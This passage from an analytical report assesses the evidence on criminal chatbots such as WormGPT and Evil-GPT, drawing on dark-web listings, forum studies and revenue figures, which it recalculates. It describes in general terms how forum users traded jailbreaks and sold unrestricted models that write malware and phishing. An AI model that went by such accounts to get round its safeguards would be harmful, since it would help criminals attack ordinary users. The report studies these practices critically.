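The researchers also looked for signs that criminals had used the products' output. For malware, they searched VirusTotal's records for the hash of each program they had generated, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and found no earlier reports of any of the programs.

This search was unlikely to find a match, because changing a single character in a file changes its hash, and a language model asked the same question twice will usually write two different programs. So criminals could have used Evil-GPT every day without producing a file identical to one of the researchers'.

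For phishing, the researchers looked for similar text and code instead of exact copies. They compared what the chatbots had written with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, all from November 2022 or later. They treated a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a sign that a criminal chatbot might have written the real example. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest web page 0.84.

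The web page search was reasonably large, but 71 emails are a tiny sample of the world's phishing. Both searches could find only material resembling answers to a handful of requests taken from adverts. Lin and colleagues caution that the number of prompts and the available public collections limited the search. Their result does not show whether anyone used WolfGPT, XXXGPT or Evil-GPT in an attack.

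*Incident 736* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names all three products and lists internet users among those allegedly harmed, but it identifies no particular attack or victim. Its description summarises the Indiana University study, as does one of the two attached articles, by Iyer. Lin and colleagues listed the entry in their conference slides as media coverage of their work. The entry also names WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, which the researchers paid for and never received.

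## What forum users wanted and what they paid for

Lin and colleagues collected several figures that suggest strong demand for criminal chatbots in 2023, but most are weaker evidence than they look. The figures cover a jump in listings, favourable reviews, heavy use of free versions and an estimate of WormGPT's earnings.

### Listings, reviews and free use

The jump from two listings to 12 in July and August 2023 is good evidence of what sellers expected, but not of how much they sold. Lin and colleagues traced the listings in their study to 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 listings across two dark-web marketplaces. Sellers also had little reason to take an advert down. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, although only four of the nine products the researchers had obtained were still working or accessible.

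Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT kept drawing positive reviews, but the researchers do not give the number of reviews or their dates. They watched the listings from August 2023 to March 2024, and all of these chatbots except FreedomGPT stopped working in early January 2024. Without dates, readers cannot tell whether any of the praise for the other three came after that.

The usage figures come from the free chatbots on FlowGPT. The researchers found 73 there that would produce malicious material, with an average of 10,603 uses each. A hundred ordinary FlowGPT chatbots averaged 3,846. In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Lin and colleagues called the ordinary chatbots a random sample. In the final version they say they picked popular chatbots by hand from the site's main page, but the average is the same, so they seem to have corrected the description without changing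 the data. The correction makes the gap more impressive, because it means the malicious chatbots were used more on average than a group chosen for its popularity.

It is unclear what people used these chatbots for. The researchers narrowed their search with a classifier for "not safe for work" text, then kept any chatbot that gave at least one usable answer to a malicious request. A chatbot built for sexual role-play could pass both steps if it also wrote code that compiled.

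One or two very popular entries can also pull up an average. *Studying Adversarial Discourse on Maliciously-Aligned LLMs*, a University of Maryland student project by Poveda and Luo, describes a free chatbot on FlowGPT that used WormGPT's name. It appeared on 8 November 2023 and had 122,800 uses by 13 December, so many people were evidently curious about WormGPT when they didn't have to pay. The chatbot appeared too late for Lin and colleagues' sample, but including it would have raised their average by about 1,500.

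### WormGPT's reported revenue

Payments are better evidence of demand because they cost the buyer money. Lin and colleagues identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used. An address is like an account number, except that anyone can look up what it has received. The team put the total received between 20 July and 12 September 2023 at $28,325 and called it "staggering", but this dollar figure does not match the amount of cryptocurrency.

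| | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 27 | 57 |
| Coins received | 0.24141306 | 2.4115588 |
| Dollar value printed in the paper | $26,783 | $1,542 |
| Price per coin that this implies | about $110,900 | about $639 |
| Approximate market price in that period | $25,000–30,000 | $1,550–1,900 |
| Value of the coins at market price | $6,000–7,200 | $3,700–4,600 |

At market prices the coins were worth roughly $9,800 to $11,800, well under half the published total. The published figures imply a bitcoin price of about $110,000, far above any price it had reached when they first appeared in January 2024. They also imply too low a price for ether, so converting on the wrong day cannot explain both errors.

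The market prices in the table are rounded, but the size of the payments also suggests that $1,542 is too low a total for the 57 ether payments. It would make the average payment $27, when the lowest monthly price reported for WormGPT was €60, or about $66. At market prices, the average ether payment was between $66 and $80, which is consistent with that price. The researchers also checked that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, and payments of $27 would not have matched.

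The most likely explanation is a conversion error. The two printed values, $26,783 and $1,542, are each about the price of one coin in October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting listings. The $28,325 total therefore appears to be the price of one bitcoin plus one ether. Multiplying those prices by the number of coins received gives about $10,200.

The final version of the paper repeats the total and changes only the monthly average, from $9,442 to $15,965. The first figure is the total divided by three calendar months, and the second is a monthly rate based on the 54 days between the first and last payments. At the market values above, the monthly average was about $5,500 to $6,700.

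The coin amounts and the count of 84 payments are reliable because anyone with the addresses can check them. It is less certain who received the money. WormGPT's seller, Last, stopped selling it on 8 August, but the final payment arrived five weeks later. Some customers may have paid late, or the addresses may have belonged to an impostor. The researchers paid for WormGPT and received nothing, so one of the 84 payments may be theirs.

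Nobody has published a comparable figure for WolfGPT, XXXGPT or Evil-GPT. Evil-GPT was priced at $10 a copy, so its seller would have needed about a thousand buyers to match even the corrected total.

### What forum users discussed in 2023

Sophos read four forums in 2023 (Exploit, XSS, BreachForums and Hack Forums) and found that AI was "not exactly a hot topic" on any of them. Two had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period.

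Many of the posts were about ordinary ChatGPT. Users swapped jailbreaks, most of them already public, and sold stolen ChatGPT accounts, especially on BreachForums. Some users were keen to try the criminal chatbots, but many doubted that they were new or any good, and a few called the sellers scammers. One Hack Forums user warned others about paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks".

The more experienced criminals on Exploit and XSS mostly discussed how they might use AI in the future, while users of BreachForums and Hack Forums tried to generate malware with it. Their malware was nearly always in Python, and Sophos saw nothing novel or sophisticated in it. The most likely customers for a $10 chatbot were therefore among the least skilled people on the forums.

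Some forum users worried about privacy. An Exploit user suspected that Microsoft might be learning from the code people generated, and would touch ChatGPT only "with heavy gloves". A BreachForums user wondered who would be the first person caught through their ChatGPT queries. WolfGPT's promise of confidentiality addressed this concern.

XSS members also had a free chatbot, which the forum's administrator set up to answer simple technical questions. It ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind XXXGPT's demo. It refused to write malware, and when a member asked for a password-guessing tool, it suggested learning ethical hacking instead. Another member got it to write an advert for freelance work.

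Sancho and Ciancaglini argued that criminals had no real need for an LLM of their own, because ChatGPT already worked well enough for them. Malware developers used it to write pieces of code, as other programmers did. In April 2023 the developer of GoMailPro, a program that criminals use to send spam, announced that it could now draft emails with ChatGPT. Hack Forums had opened a section called "Dark AI", but most of the criminal conversation about AI was about getting around ChatGPT's restrictions or finding an alternative. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no meaningful discussion of open models such as Llama and Falcon, which anyone building a criminal LLM would have needed. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT catered to people who wanted to use ChatGPT without refusals and without an account in their own name, but those people could get the same thing from a free jailbreak and a stolen account.

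Poveda and Luo collected 111 posts from Dread, a dark-web forum, 92 about FraudGPT and 19 about WormGPT. In 23 of them the writer wanted help getting access, and in 22 the writer wanted to know what the product could do. Ten were negative about the product and two were positive. In a separate sample of 50 posts about WormGPT, mostly from ordinary hacking forums, eight were about how to buy it and three were about how to avoid paying. The samples are small and the students bought nothing themselves, but they sorted the posts into more than a dozen categories, and none was for users describing something they had done with a criminal chatbot.

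### Three years of forum threads

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words, found 808,526 threads, and kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

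Many of these threads had little to do with AI because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt". A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, only 11 of which were about AI, and the researchers never counted more than 100 threads a month in those 11. WormGPT's name appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any time. These counts are probably too low, because the program did not assign a topic to 44% of the threads from six boards devoted to AI.

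Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They drew 300 threads at random and 300 from across the topics, and used an LLM to pick out the other 2,603, which were meant to be about coding with AI. The LLM's selection alone would have been misleading, because it made AI-assisted coding look common and left out more widespread uses that the researchers found in the random threads.

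Hughes and colleagues use the forums' term for criminal chatbots, "Dark AI". They found periods of great interest in these products, but little of that interest was practical. Many users asked for free access, and users speculated at length about the future of crime. Some excitedly reported that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, though it usually did so in very general terms. Users wrote very little about whether the products were useful, and the researchers found no significant evidence that a beginner had learned from one or built a working tool with it.

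As further support, the paper quotes a developer who admitted that a much-reported product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. The paper doesn't name the product and dates the post to 2024, but the wording is almost identical to Last's farewell message of August 2023, so it should not count as a second confession.

Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and users turned mostly to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some switched to open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but these models were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards work, in the limited sense that they add enough trouble to put off beginners.

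Forum users talked about criminal chatbots much more than they used them. One explanation is that newcomers tried the chatbots and posted the results partly to fit in, just as newcomers to hacking forums have long bought trivial tools or installed Kali Linux, an operating system associated with hackers.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI had hardly lowered the bar to becoming a cybercriminal, although Sancho and Ciancaglini also concluded that ChatGPT had "tremendously lowered" it. Beginners could already get ready-made scripts, and the people who benefited from AI when writing code mostly knew how to program. AI made more difference to high-volume schemes such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, and the people running those generally used mainstream products. Hughes and colleagues' evidence is better on this point because it covers three years of attempts, whereas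 Sancho and Ciancaglini were writing within a year of ChatGPT's release.

Two other academic studies had broadly similar findings. Hughes and colleagues describe a February 2026 study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which analysed 160 threads collected by security companies. Most users in those threads were trying to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools, and very few had succeeded with Dark AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) covers fraud discussions on Dread and divides a fraud into six stages. Most of the discussion of AI concerned the stage of acquiring tools and skills. The stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together had only eight AI-related events, out of more than 1,000.

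### What sellers offered in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users began using Anthropic's model Claude widely for coding, though again mostly for generic programming. Scammers then pretended to resell access to it.

Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which draws largely on posts from the spring of 2026, also describes a trade in access to mainstream AI. Sellers offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokers or shared accounts. Two sellers attracted interest quickly despite being new to the marketplaces. Since 1 January, more people had also been advertising for prompt engineers, who specialise in getting useful answers from a model.

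Other sellers used AI mainly for marketing. One promoted an update to Cobalt Strike, an established tool for controlling hacked computers, by mentioning a connection to Claude. Sophos thought such additions mostly made a tool more convenient and did not give it new abilities. Another seller launched Apex AI, a product for card fraud, hacking and writing malware, with a pitch much like the ones sellers used in 2023. Sophos did not verify what any of these products could do.

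### A growing threat or a fad

Security companies often describe criminal chatbots as a growing threat. Unit 42 argues that WormGPT established "the blueprint, the demand and the brand" for its successors. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, based on what Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon said. Unit 42 and Halcyon both sell protection against such threats. A growing number of products is also better evidence of supply than of demand. Sophos and Trend Micro sell protection too, but their scepticism in 2023 is more persuasive because raising alarm would have served their business better.

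The sceptics may have missed some successful uses of criminal chatbots. Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues sampled, and a gang that had found a profitable use would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot see private conversations or invitation-only groups, but they reply that a method that works usually leads to a trade in tools and guides on these forums, and they found no such trade. This is a strong argument about beginners, who were the natural market for Evil-GPT, but a much weaker one about skilled groups, who may not have needed the forums at all.

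The data also stop in July 2026, and AI companies have released more capable models since. A beginner may now get more out of AI than anyone in the archive did. That would not change the conclusions about 2023, but it is a reason not to assume that the quiet of those three years will continue.

Sellers are still launching dedicated chatbots. In August, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a warning from the security company Trellix about a new service for criminals that its sellers advertised as uncensored. In September, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Sophos had found another, Luciferus, which was sold by subscription and could generate malware. Its selling point was that customers would not need to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude. If working jailbreaks are now as scarce as forum users complain,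 not needing one is more useful than it was in 2023, when anyone could copy a jailbreak from a public website. Demand for dedicated products could therefore be recovering.

Dark-web sellers were still passing off ordinary models as special AI for hacking, and experts thought the buyers were overpaying, according to Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from 1 December. A day later, CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) identified the customers as novice attackers and put the usual subscription at $20 to $50.
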